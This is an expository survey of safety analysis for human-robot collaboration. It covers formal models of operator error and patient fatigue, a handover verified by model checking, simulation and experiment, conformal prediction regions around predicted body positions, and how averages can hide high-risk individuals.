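Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications*, define errors in temporal logic. Each human action has a status, such as "waiting" when everything is ready for it or "done" when it is complete. The worker's decision to start is a separate proposition. In simplified form, two of the definitions are

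late ⇔ start ∧ (the action has earlier been waiting for at least Δ)

omitted ⇔ G ¬start ∧ (the action has earlier been waiting for at least Δ)

where Δ is the time the worker has to begin. A repetition occurs when the action is already done and the worker starts it again, or carries on without noticing that it is complete. The model also includes errors of place, such as standing too close to the robot, and actions done badly, such as fitting a part loosely. It leaves out the causes of errors, so a repetition counts the same whether the worker is tired, untrained or distracted.

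The researchers applied the model to a workcell where a person and a robot prepare a pallet for a machine tool, one placing the parts while the other drives the screws. The model divides the floor into regions, gives speed and force four levels, from none to high, and scores risk as 0, 1 or 2. The specification required that whenever the risk reached 2, a protective measure was active and the risk fell below 2 at the next step.

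A tool called Zot searched every run of the model up to 30 steps long and found a violation within seconds. The risk stayed at 2 for two steps in a row, even though protective measures were active. The worker was repeating an action, and the robot could trap their arm. Limiting the robot's force had been enough for a worker who made no mistakes, but not for this one, so the researchers also limited its speed.

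Zot's exhaustive search missed another dangerous situation because the definition of a hazard did not cover it. A worker who had mistakenly begun a step from a different task was moving quickly towards the robot, which was at rest. The researchers had assumed that a robot resting in its home position could do no harm, and they noticed the problem only when they read through a simulated run. They consider such behaviour very unlikely, but a hand moving at 1.6 m/s can exceed the energy limit for blunt contact even if the robot's arm is still.

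Askarpour and colleagues chose not to use probabilities, partly because they had no realistic figures. An earlier model they mention, of how fatigue and proficiency affect operators, relied on fictional data. They also wanted a protective measure for every error that engineers consider relevant, however rare. This makes the analysis less sensitive to differences between people, because someone who repeats an action every day gets the same protection as someone who does it once a year.

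Differences between people still matter because of the time limit and the cap on errors. Suppose the time limit Δ is 10 seconds and the model allows three errors per task. A worker with arthritis who needs 12 seconds to begin each action is late every time and exceeds the cap on the fourth action. The model does not cover what happens after that.

### Tired patients and random choices

Some dangers build up gradually, such as the exhaustion of a patient following a robot through a hospital. Livia Lestingi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano model such dangers with stochastic hybrid automata. Like ordinary automata, these switch between states such as "walking" and "standing". Within each state, equations describe how quantities such as fatigue change continuously. Chance can affect both the equations and the switches.

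Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, take their fatigue equation from ergonomics. Fatigue F runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted):

walking: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀) e^(−λt)

resting: F(t) = F₀ e^(−ρt)

Here F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the current spell of walking or resting, and t is the time since then. The person tires at rate λ and recovers at rate ρ. If both rates are 0.005 per second, a rested patient who walks for five minutes reaches a fatigue of 0.78. Two minutes' rest lowers it to 0.43, and another five minutes' walk raises it to 0.87. A patient who tires half as fast but recovers at the same rate would be at 0.66 after the same sequence.

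The researchers analyse such models with statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many random simulations. If 270 of 300 simulated missions succeed, for example, the estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 93%. The method avoids searching every possible run, but it produces an estimate rather than a proof.

*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) is an early application. In its scenario, a robot leads a patient along a corridor at 0.65 m/s, and the specification concerns the probability that the patient collapses while the robot is moving. That probability was negligible for the first five minutes but exceeded 90% after two hours.

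The simulated corridor had no end, and the robot stopped and started at random, regardless of the patient's condition. The researchers set the patient's fatigue and recovery rates to 0.005 so that a patient would be exhausted after about 15 minutes of continuous walking. Halving the fatigue rate would double that time. The 90% figure is therefore a reason to make the robot monitor fatigue, not a prediction about real patients. Lestingi and colleagues suggest that the robot could pause when the patient falls behind.

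The 2023 model has five fatigue profiles: young and healthy, young and sick, elderly and healthy, elderly and sick, and people with a severe respiratory illness that makes walking difficult. Each profile has its own normal distributions for the two rates. The model draws a new rate whenever the person starts to walk or rest, since the same person's rate varies from one spell to the next. But a patient who tires unusually fast in one spell is then no more likely than others with the same profile to do so in the next. Over a long mission the fast and slow spells tend to average out, so the model may understate how many patients become exhausted.

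The model represents free will as a random choice, with a profile of low, normal, high or disabled. When the robot's controller tells the person to walk or stop, the person obeys with some probability and otherwise carries on. The person may also start or stop without any instruction. At regular intervals the model draws a random number, and the person switches between walking and standing still if the number reaches a threshold. With numbers from 0 to 100, a threshold of 98 and one draw per second, a walking person would have a 2% chance of stopping each second and a 30% chance of walking for a full minute.

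Each choice is independent of earlier ones, so a patient on a twentieth visit behaves like one on a first. Lestingi explains in the doctoral thesis *Model-Driven Development of Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (2023) that the model does not distinguish between people who ignore an instruction on purpose and people who do so by accident. The distinction can matter when the controller repeats an instruction. If every patient ignores one instruction in five at random, only one in 625 will ignore an instruction all four times it is given. If instead one patient in five is hard of hearing and misses every instruction, the figure is one in five.

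Designers can combine these profiles with six kinds of interaction. A person may follow the robot, lead it, wait for a delivery, compete with it for an item, help it by opening a door, or receive close assistance such as feeding. One example compares two missions in a T-shaped corridor. In one, a robot with 40% battery charge leads a sick young patient to the waiting room and then brings a medical kit to an elderly doctor. In the other, a robot with 90% charge follows the doctor to fetch a kit and then leads the patient to the waiting room. Designers can ask for each mission's probability of success within a time limit and for the highest fatigue to expect.

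In *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023) add several types of human error with adjustable likelihoods. They find that the chosen likelihoods affect the results, so it is important to know where the values come from.

To test the 2023 model, Lestingi and colleagues ran benchmark scenarios with a real mobile robot and compared the observed range of success rates with the predicted range. Where necessary, an operator controlled a virtual person. The operator makes real decisions about when to walk and stop but does not tire as a patient would, so these runs test the robot, its battery and its controller better than they test the fatigue equation.

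### Revising the model from recorded behaviour

In a short overview with the same title as the thesis, Lestingi acknowledges that people may do things the model does not cover, which would invalidate the earlier analysis. The algorithm L*SHA therefore builds a new human model from recordings of the robot at work.

L*SHA extends L*, a 1987 method in which one program, the learner, reconstructs an automaton by querying another, the teacher. The teacher in L* has complete knowledge of the system, while the teacher in L*SHA has only the recordings. The learner selects a sequence of events, such as the robot setting off, stopping and setting off again. It then queries the teacher for the equation that describes the person's fatigue after that sequence and the variation in the equation's rates. If the recordings contain too few examples, the teacher requests more.

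Sequences with the same answers lead to the same state of the new automaton, and a sequence with different answers adds a state. For example, if patients recover more slowly when leaning on a handrail than when sitting down, and the sensors register the difference, the algorithm can replace the single resting state with two. The algorithm stops when the automaton is consistent with everything recorded so far. The designers then repeat the verification with the new model.

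The version in the overview did not learn how likely each switch between states is. It could learn that patients sometimes sit down but not how often, and the probability of a successful mission may depend on that. In some of the tests in the thesis, Lestingi compared the learned automata with known reference automata. This checks that the algorithm can recover a known model, which is easier than capturing the behaviour of real patients. Also, if a patient recovers over two months of recordings, a model that pools them all may be inaccurate for both the first week and the last.

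### One handover, checked three ways

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016) applies model checking, simulation and physical experiment to the same handover task. A humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

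For model checking, the researchers used PRISM, which calculates exact probabilities from a model. They assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time and that the person never became bored or distracted. PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100%. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, because the robot kept dropping the leg, which the PRISM model had not included as a possibility. In tests, the real gripper failed in only 3 of 100 attempts, so the simulated failure rate was too high.

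Ten volunteers then made ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times. After the researchers adjusted the simulation to match these failures, its success rate was 87.8% over 500 runs.

Putting the measured sensor errors into PRISM made almost no difference at first. The modelled sensors could keep taking readings until they got the right one, while the measured error rates were for whole handovers. With one reading per handover, the result fell to 90.0%. Adding the dropped legs and a rare software crash brought it to

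0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 88.0%.

The three methods now agreed to within 0.2 percentage points, but mainly because the researchers had fitted two of them to the experiment. Webster and colleagues accept that the experiment alone would have given a similar figure, though they argue that the agreement increases confidence in it. Combining the methods was more useful for finding faults that one method would have missed. The software crash occurred once in the 500 simulations, and at that rate 100 physical tests would have had only an 18% chance of revealing it.

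The methods still gave different results for other requirements, as shown below. The percentages are probabilities from PRISM, and the counts are the number of tests in which the robot met the requirement.

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, the robot does not let go | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
| If the person is ready, the robot hands over the leg | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
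| The robot times out or decides whether to let go | 99.8% | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| The robot starts at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Within 10 cm of the person, the robot's hand stays below 250 mm/s | not modelled | never arose | 90 of 90 |

The simulation and the experiment disagreed on the requirement about handing over to a person who is ready because they defined "ready" differently. In the simulation, a person was ready if the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could not cause a violation. In the experiment, observers judged readiness from what the person was doing. The PRISM model contained no speeds or distances, so model checking, the most exhaustive method, could not check two of the requirements most directly related to injury.

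The 88% is also an average across volunteers, who each succeeded in between six and ten of their ten handovers. The researchers attributed all seven undetected pulls to people pulling more gently than usual. Two of the ten volunteers accounted for four of these, though with so few handovers each, this could be chance. But a frail person might pull gently every time, and in the model, each missed pull would still be a random sensor error with a probability of 7.1%. Eight of the volunteers worked or studied in robotics, none had a disability that affected the task, and all had practised until they succeeded three times in a row.

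### A safe average and an unsafe worker

Even if every probability is correct, an average can hide people at much higher risk, just as the dressing robot's 90% detection rate could hide a user with a tremor. Suppose that 90% of the workers at a factory are careful and 10% are hurried. The hazard is a hand under the moving screwdriver, and its probability per shift is 0.002 for a careful worker and 0.05 for a hurried one. For a worker chosen at random it is

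0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068.

If the specification requires a probability of at most 0.01, the system passes, although the probability for each hurried worker is five times that limit. With 100 workers doing 200 shifts a year each, the factory could expect 136 hazards a year, 100 of them involving the ten hurried workers. The system would fail if more than one in six workers were hurried, perhaps before a delivery deadline, because the average would then exceed 0.01.

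There are several ways to avoid relying on the average.

| Check | Result | Verdict against a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all workers | 0.0068 | passes |
| Each profile separately | 0.002 and 0.05 | fails for hurried workers |
| Average, with a range for each probability | 0.002 to 0.019 | undecided |
| Worst case, if workers can change profile during a shift | 0.125 | fails |

Checking each profile separately is the simplest remedy, but five fatigue profiles and four free-will profiles already make 20 combinations to check. The designers also have to know which profiles exist, because "hurried" may itself be an average over experienced and new workers. If the check fails for one profile, the factory must either slow the robot for everyone or find out which workers fit that profile, which may mean monitoring them.

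When data are scarce, ranges represent the uncertainty better than single figures. The result in the table assumes that 5% to 20% of workers are hurried, and that the hazard probability is between 0.02 and 0.08 for hurried workers and between 0.001 and 0.004 for careful ones. But with ranges, the check may give no verdict until someone collects more data. Like a single figure, a range for the average can hide a small group unless the designers calculate a separate range for each profile.

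The worst-case probability of a hazard can be higher than the probability under any single worker profile. Suppose the hazard occurs when a worker leaves a housing loose and then reaches in to fix it while the arm is moving. Hurried workers leave a housing loose in 25% of shifts and reach in during 20% of those shifts, which gives a probability of 0.05. Careful workers leave one loose in 0.4% of shifts and reach in during half of those, which gives 0.002. Someone who is hurried before lunch and careful afterwards could combine the two higher figures, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

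To find this combination, the model checker has to treat the change of profile as a free choice and search for the most dangerous one. Ordinary statistical model checking cannot do this because each simulation needs a probability for every choice. Exact tools can, but only on smaller models. A robot that meets the limit in the worst case will also work more slowly beside careful people, who are 90% of the workforce in this example.

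### Checking the probabilities against real shifts

None of these checks covers a behaviour missing from the model. If a worker tapes down the start button to save time, the real risk may rise sharply, but the results in the table stay the same. Recordings could reveal the tape if the sensors register it and the worker uses it while being recorded.

Confirming the probabilities would take a great deal of observation. To show with 95% confidence that one careful worker's hazard probability is no more than 0.002 per shift, researchers would need about 1,500 shifts without a hazard. At 200 shifts a year, that would take seven and a half years, during which the worker's behaviour would probably change. Fifty workers could complete the same number of shifts in six weeks, but the result would be an average over all fifty.

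## Statistical guarantees from recorded movement

Hazards at the screwdriving table may be years apart, but the worker reaches towards the arm hundreds of times in a shift, and a camera can record every reach. Conformal prediction uses such recordings to set a region around a person's predicted position that contains the true position at a chosen rate. It requires no theory of why people move as they do. The regions can be much smaller than those based on a person's top speed, which lets the robot keep working with people nearby, but a certain share of them will not contain the person.

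### From past errors to a region

Suppose a program predicts where the worker's hand will be in 0.4 s, the time the arm needs to brake. Engineers train the program on one set of recordings and then run it on 19 reaches that were not in the training set. For each reach, they measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the hand. In order of size, the errors in centimetres are

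2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 25.

The engineers want a region that contains the hand at least 90% of the time. They take the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Here n is the number of held-out errors, α is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean "round up". With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 18, and the 18th smallest error is 17 cm. The robot then treats the hand as being within 17 cm of each new prediction.

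If the next reach resembles the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest. This holds however poor the program is, because larger errors produce a larger ball.

For a 95% target, k is 19 and the radius is 25 cm. For 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so no finite ball meets the target. A finite ball for a target of 1 − α requires at least 1/α − 1 errors, which is 99 for a 99% target and 9,999 for 99.99%.

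The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, the condition that shuffling the new reach together with the calibration reaches would not change their joint distribution. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) explains how grouped data break this condition. In its example, pupils from the same classroom resemble each other more than they resemble a pupil from a new classroom. Reaches by the same worker are alike in the same way, and successive camera frames are almost identical. A thousand frames of one worker therefore contain much less information about a new worker than one frame from each of a thousand workers.

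Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the true coverage for a single set follows a beta distribution. With 19 reaches and a 90% target, about 8% of calibration sets give a ball that contains fewer than 80% of future positions. With 1,000 reaches, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. If engineers calibrate a robot once and then use it for months, its coverage throughout that time depends on the one set they collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) makes this objection about hospitals, and argues that guarantees for a single calibration are informative only if the calibration set is very large.

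### From camera images to spheres around joints

Thumm and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the whole body in their work on camera-based safety. Two cameras film the person, and a neural network finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is. The software combines the two views into a three-dimensional pose. A second network takes the last 50 poses (two seconds at 25 frames per second) and predicts the next ten (0.4 s). It also estimates the uncertainty of each predicted position, taking into account the uncertainty of the input poses.

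The researchers then score the errors on held-out recordings. The score is not the raw distance but

score = (distance from predicted to actual position) / σ

where σ is the network's estimate of the standard deviation in the direction where it is most uncertain. If q is the k-th smallest score, the region for a new prediction is a sphere of radius q × σ. Suppose q is 5. A clearly visible wrist with a σ of 2 cm gets a sphere of 10 cm radius, and a half-hidden wrist with a σ of 6 cm gets one of 30 cm. Each joint has its own q for each of the ten time steps, and the target is 99.99% for every sphere.

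The spheres replace the speed-based regions in SARA shield, the safety shield that stops the arm if its path might cross a sphere. The top speed is now used only between predicted time steps, when the spheres grow at 2.0 m/s.

The guarantee holds only if inputs resemble the calibration data, so the software also scores how unfamiliar each image and each sequence of poses is. The researchers set the thresholds so that the software rejects about 10% of familiar inputs. These rejections create a problem because the prediction needs 50 poses in a row. If the software rejected 5% of poses at random, 92.3% of 50-pose sequences would contain at least one gap.

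The software therefore fills each gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion prediction only if the sequence looks familiar and the last three poses came from the cameras. Otherwise it keeps using the old prediction, which runs out after 0.4 s. In tests on recordings, this raised the share of time steps with a valid prediction from 68.7% to 74.7% and increased the average position error by 1.9%. Without a valid prediction the arm would presumably have to stop, so the detector may considerably reduce its working time.

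It is unclear how much this improves safety. The image detector distinguished ordinary images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, and the motion detector did nearly as well at recognising sequences of poses in shuffled order. Both tests are much easier than recognising that a worker has a tremor. In the main safety test, the detectors removed only two of 436 failed predictions. The other failures followed images and movements that looked familiar. The same would probably happen if a worker who had been moving normally suddenly lunged for a falling screw.

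### Smaller regions and more misses

The researchers compared several kinds of region on Human3.6M, a public set of recordings of seven people performing everyday actions such as walking, eating and phoning. The speed model in the table starts with the last measured pose, adds a conformal margin for measurement error, and expands the result at 2.0 m/s, the speed from ISO 13855. The last column gives an upper limit on dangerous failures, calculated as described below.

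| Type of region | Misses per million joint positions | Median volume | 95th percentile of volume | Dangerous failures per million hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed model | 5 | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0.16 |
| Conformal, separate threshold for each joint and time | 160 | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 0.95 |
| Conformal, one threshold for the whole prediction | 1 | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0.02 |
| Network's own uncertainty, not calibrated | 6,800 | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 16,100 |

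The regions with separate thresholds had a median volume 7.6 times smaller than those of the speed model. But the cruder speed model missed far less often, and its limit on dangerous failures was about a sixth as high. Smaller regions should let the arm do more work, although Thumm and colleagues did not measure the arm's output.

The version with one threshold deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. For each calibration example, it uses the worst score among all joints and times, so the 99.99% applies to the whole prediction. Separate thresholds give a weaker guarantee, because a prediction consists of 13 × 10 = 130 spheres, and if each misses once in 10,000 times, up to 1.3% of predictions could contain at least one miss. The single threshold gave a median volume 40% below the speed model's and the lowest failure limit of all. However, its largest regions were about twice the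 size of the speed model's largest, so the arm would stop more often when the network was unsure.

The last row of the table shows why calibration matters. Without it, the network greatly underestimated its own uncertainty, and the calculated limit was 16,100 dangerous failures per million hours.

### The calculation behind 9.5 in ten million

Machinery standards grade safety functions by PFH_D, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Collaborative robots commonly have to reach performance level d, which requires a PFH_D below one in a million. Thumm and colleagues report at most 9.5 in ten million for the regions with separate thresholds, with 99.999% confidence. They count as a dangerous failure any contact that happens after the shield has approved the movement. This requires a failed prediction, in which at least one joint leaves its sphere. The formula is

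PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F)

where N is the number of checks per hour, P(F) is the probability that a prediction fails, and P(D | F) is the probability that a failed prediction leads to dangerous contact.

The shield checks the arm's movement every 4 ms, so N = 3,600 / 0.004 = 900,000.

The researchers estimated P(F) from the test recordings. Consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses and tend to fail together, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent predictions. The researchers reduced the sample size to allow for this and calculated an upper confidence limit of 1.3%.

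To estimate P(D | F), they replayed the failed predictions around a simulated robot that was picking up and placing objects. They put the person at random positions and orientations, and started the robot at random points in its movement. Out of 265 billion placements, four led to dangerous contact. The proportion is so small partly because a prediction counts as failed even if an ankle is a centimetre outside its sphere while the arm is on the other side of the room. The upper confidence limit works out at about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and so

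PFH_D ≤ 900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

For 500 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year, this amounts to at most about one dangerous contact a year in total.

### What the figure rests on

The figure is based on very few people. Five of the seven people in Human3.6M supplied the training data. The researchers used half of the sixth person's recordings for validation and half for calibration, then tested the system on the seventh person. The 99.999% confidence therefore applies to more recordings like those of the one test subject. The 265 billion placements vary where that person stands, and each failed prediction appears in roughly 600 million of them, but they add no information about how anyone else moves.

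The miss rate for the test subject was 1.6 in 10,000, above the target of 1 in 10,000. This is a small sign of a difference between people. The calibration subject may have been easier to predict, but the gap could also be chance, and one test subject is not enough to tell.

The researchers also removed movements above 2.0 m/s from the test data. This makes the comparison fair to the speed model, but sudden movements are probably among the hardest to predict, so removing them may also improve the learned regions' results.

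The simulated distribution of positions has a direct effect on the result. It keeps a person within 10 m of the robot at all times, but in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. A worker at the screwdriving table whose hands are in the arm's path for 5 seconds out of every 30 would be there for 10 minutes per hour. If the risk is proportional to that time, the limit becomes

9.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 10 / 2.3 = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶

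or four times the maximum for performance level d. The result would already exceed the maximum at a little over 2.4 minutes per hour.

The simulation also assumes that people move in the same way wherever the robot is. Nobody recorded in Human3.6M was working with a robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticises an earlier method for mobile robots on the same grounds, because it calibrated its regions on simulated crowds with no robot in them. Once a robot is present, people adjust their movements to it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

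Thumm and colleagues describe their bound as "necessary but not sufficient" for performance level d. The standard also covers hardware redundancy, fault detection and software faults, and their system has a single channel with no backup. In their tests with a real robot arm and one depth camera, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they do not report the number of trials. Processing each frame typically took 66 ms on a powerful desktop computer, in which time a hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels 13 cm. The researchers leave guarantees on processing time, and tests on a larger and more diverse set of people, to future work.

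### Testing on the same people

Other recent studies of movement separate calibration and test subjects even less. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, shuffle short stretches of recorded movement, calibrate on 512 of them and test on the next 1,024, so stretches from the same person can be in both sets. Shuffling makes the data closer to exchangeable, as the mathematics assumes, but it tests coverage for people whose data the system has already used. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that if conditions change, their 95% regions are an empirical calibration, not a guarantee.

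*CRISP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single person from Human3.6M for both calibration and testing. The target was 90% for the whole body over the whole prediction, and the measured result was 90.3%. The method makes the regions smaller by taking into account that errors at neighbouring joints are related. For example, if the predicted elbow is too far left, the predicted wrist probably is too.

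They also tested the method on recordings of assembly work beside a robot, which include 226 collisions. The system gave a warning if the predicted body came within 20 cm of the arm, or if at least 20% of the region around either wrist overlapped the danger zone. In a test on two operators, adding the regions raised the share of dangerous situations detected from 47% to 68%, but lowered the share of warnings that were justified from 82% to 65%. The system still missed about a third of the dangerous situations, even though the regions met their 90% target almost exactly on recordings without collisions. Movements that end in a collision may be harder to predict than ordinary work, and meeting the target on ordinary work does not mean the regions will meet it on those movements.

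Medicine provides a clearer example of how far coverage can fall in a new population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Four met the target on patients from the original data set, but coverage for all five was between 21% and 25% on patients from a different source.

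### Average coverage and individual coverage

Exchangeable data would not fully solve the problem, because the guarantee is still an average. Suppose a factory has 20 workers who each reach towards the arm 300 times per shift, and the regions contain the hand in 99% of all reaches. Perhaps the regions miss each worker three times per shift. But they could also work perfectly for 19 workers and cover only 80% of the reaches of the twentieth, since

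(19 × 100% + 80%) / 20 = 99%.

The twentieth worker then accounts for all 60 misses in every shift. With 100 workers, the regions could miss every reach of one worker and still have the same average.

If the overall miss rate is α and one person makes a share π of the movements, that person's miss rate can be as high as α/π. The same holds for PFH_D. If the average for 20 workers is 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours and all the failures involve one of them, that worker's rate is 19 per million hours.

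Such a concentration is plausible, as it was for the dressing robot, because a tremor or a loose sleeve affects every reach a person makes. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), applied researchers sometimes mistake ordinary conformal prediction for a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden shortfalls of this kind in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Overall coverage was on target, but it fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups with high genetic risk or more severe disease. For groups defined by sex, age, education or race, the average shortfall was zero, although coverage for patients aged 80 and over was about five points short. These forecasts were of test results, not movement, but if the same pattern holds for robots, checking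 coverage by age and sex could miss the workers who most need protection. It would then be better to group workers by whatever makes their movements unusual.

### Protecting individuals

No method can guarantee coverage for every possible kind of person without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that, if people's characteristics vary continuously, such a guarantee would require regions of infinite size. The available methods instead guarantee coverage for a named person, a named group or any group that makes up a large enough share of the workforce. The table gives the minimum calibration data each method needs before it can produce a finite region.

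| Remedy | 99% target | 99.99% target |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on the worker's own reaches | 99 reaches | 9,999 reaches |
| Calibrate on other people, to cover a new worker | 99 people | 9,999 people |
| Tighten the overall target, to protect anyone who makes at least 5% of the reaches | 1,999 reaches | 199,999 reaches |

The most direct remedy is to calibrate on the worker's own reaches. At one reach every 30 seconds, a worker would supply 99 reaches in 50 minutes, but 9,999 would take more than ten eight-hour shifts, during which the worker would probably get used to the robot. With only 99 reaches, the results also depend heavily on which ones happen to be recorded. In simulations in *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026), each of several data holders had 100 calibration points. Coverage varied widely when holders used only their own points,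 while some methods that pooled everyone's data missed the target because the data differed between holders. A method that used the other holders' data and corrected for the differences came close to the target with much less variation.

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) calibrates an assistive robot arm to one user. The user steers with a joystick, and the software has to work out which arm movement the user wants. Calibration requires examples in which the intended movement is known, and providing them can tire a disabled user. The method widens its prediction regions after a miss and narrows them after a success, so it doesn't need exchangeability, but it guarantees the miss rate only in the long run. With the paper's settings and a 10% target, the formula guarantees nothing before about 180 steps, and it takes about 18,000 steps to guarantee an observed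 miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

To cover a worker the robot has never seen, Lee and colleagues treat each person as one unit, whether that person contributed ten reaches or ten thousand. Their guarantee requires that the new worker be exchangeable with the people in the calibration set. With K calibration people, a finite region can guarantee at most K/(K + 1) coverage. The camera study had one calibration subject, so its limit is 50%. Its regions may well work for most people, but its data cannot guarantee 99.99% coverage for a new person unless one assumes that people move alike. Even with the 9,999 people needed to reach 99.99%, the guarantee would be an average over new workers, some of whom would have lower coverage.

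Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, combine data from a new person with data from other people. They use half of the new person's first few observations to adapt the predictions to that person, and the other half for calibration alongside the other people's data. If a new worker has made 50 reaches and every colleague has made 100, a 99% region requires 67 colleagues by their formula, instead of 99. They assume that a person's observations all come from one unchanging distribution, which would be untrue of a worker who is tiring or still learning. They tested the method on simulated data and an American income survey, and nobody seems to have tried it on movement.

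Calibrating by group requires less data from each person. Engineers choose the groups in advance, such as workers with and without a tremor, and calculate a threshold for each. A worker may belong to several groups, and *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a way to reach the target coverage in all of them at once. Small groups are still a problem. When Zhong and colleagues calibrated each high-risk group of patients separately, many groups had too few patients, so coverage fell short in 71% of cases, compared with 44% when they used one threshold for everyone. They then brought 91% of the groups up to the target by making better use of the data and never letting a group's threshold fall below the general one. The regions were typically 1.2 times as wide as with a general threshold, but 2.1 times as wide for patients who scored above 4 on a scale of dementia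 severity. Wider regions would make a robot stop more often, so the workers who are hardest to predict would get the least help from it.

More diverse recordings would help with every remedy, and a 99.99% guarantee for new workers is impossible without them. But adding 50 people with tremors to a set of 10,000 would hardly change a threshold calculated for everyone, because they would make up only 0.5% of the data. If only the mix of people differs, engineers can give more weight to the recordings that resemble the new workforce. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that this works if engineers know how the mix has changed and if people with the same characteristics behave as they did in the recordings. A factory with more older workers could use the method if older workers there move like the older people in the data set.

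A larger margin is the simplest remedy because it doesn't require identifying the workers or sorting them into groups. To guarantee 99% coverage to anyone who makes at least 5% of the reaches, the engineers set the overall miss rate to 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, a coverage target of 99.95%. This enlarges the regions for everyone, including people whose movements were easy to predict.

A factory could also start each new worker with the speed model and switch to smaller, personal regions once it had enough recordings. But the worker would have made those recordings beside a more cautious robot. Under the speed model, the arm at the screwdriving table stops whenever the worker leans in. After the switch it keeps moving, and the worker may start to reach around it, which none of the recordings would show. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a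 "chicken-and-egg" problem, because a change in the robot's behaviour changes how people move, which can invalidate the calibration that justified the change. It updates the robot in steps and enlarges the regions by a bound on how much people's behaviour can shift at each step. Other methods recalibrate while the robot is working, as in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026).

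## Experiments on how people change, and models that update

Kress-Gazit and colleagues give no measurements for their claim that people grow less careful around a familiar machine, and few experiments have followed people for more than one or two sessions. There is reasonable evidence that caution, trust and fatigue change within hours, but much less evidence about changes over months.

### Getting used to a machine

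In *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), a wheeled humanoid robot drove towards each of 28 people twice. It started 3.7 m away, and the person said "stop" when it came uncomfortably close. On average, people stopped it at 0.35 m the first time and at 0.19 m the second, a few minutes later. The effect size (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) was 0.81.

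That figure also implies that the changes varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of about 20 cm compared with an average change of 16 cm. Some people must have let the robot come much closer, while others probably kept the same distance or a larger one. People who kept further away the first time also tended to do so the second time (r = 0.58), so there were both lasting differences between people and changes within each person. The researchers had excluded the two most cautious people as statistical outliers because they stopped the robot more than a metre away on its second approach.

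People also become comfortable quickly. In *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, ratings of perceived safety rose from 3.91 to 4.27 between the first and second four-minute sessions beside a moving arm, then levelled off at 4.30. Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* that first-time users were more comfortable, and their comfort fluctuated less, when the robot shared less of their workspace. The robot's speed had no significant effect.

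The closest measurement of carelessness, as distinct from comfort, comes from road construction. Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021), in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, put 32 students in virtual reality and had them sweep a road with a real broom. A sweeping machine repeatedly drove up behind them, sounding an alarm, and turned back at a set distance. An eye tracker recorded whether they looked round and how far away the machine was when they did.

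Some people habitually look round earlier than others. To remove this difference, the researchers rescaled each person's checking distances so that 0 was that person's shortest and 1 the longest. In the first session the rescaled distance fell by an average of 0.023 per minute, which would amount to almost half the scale in 20 minutes. Four people never looked round.

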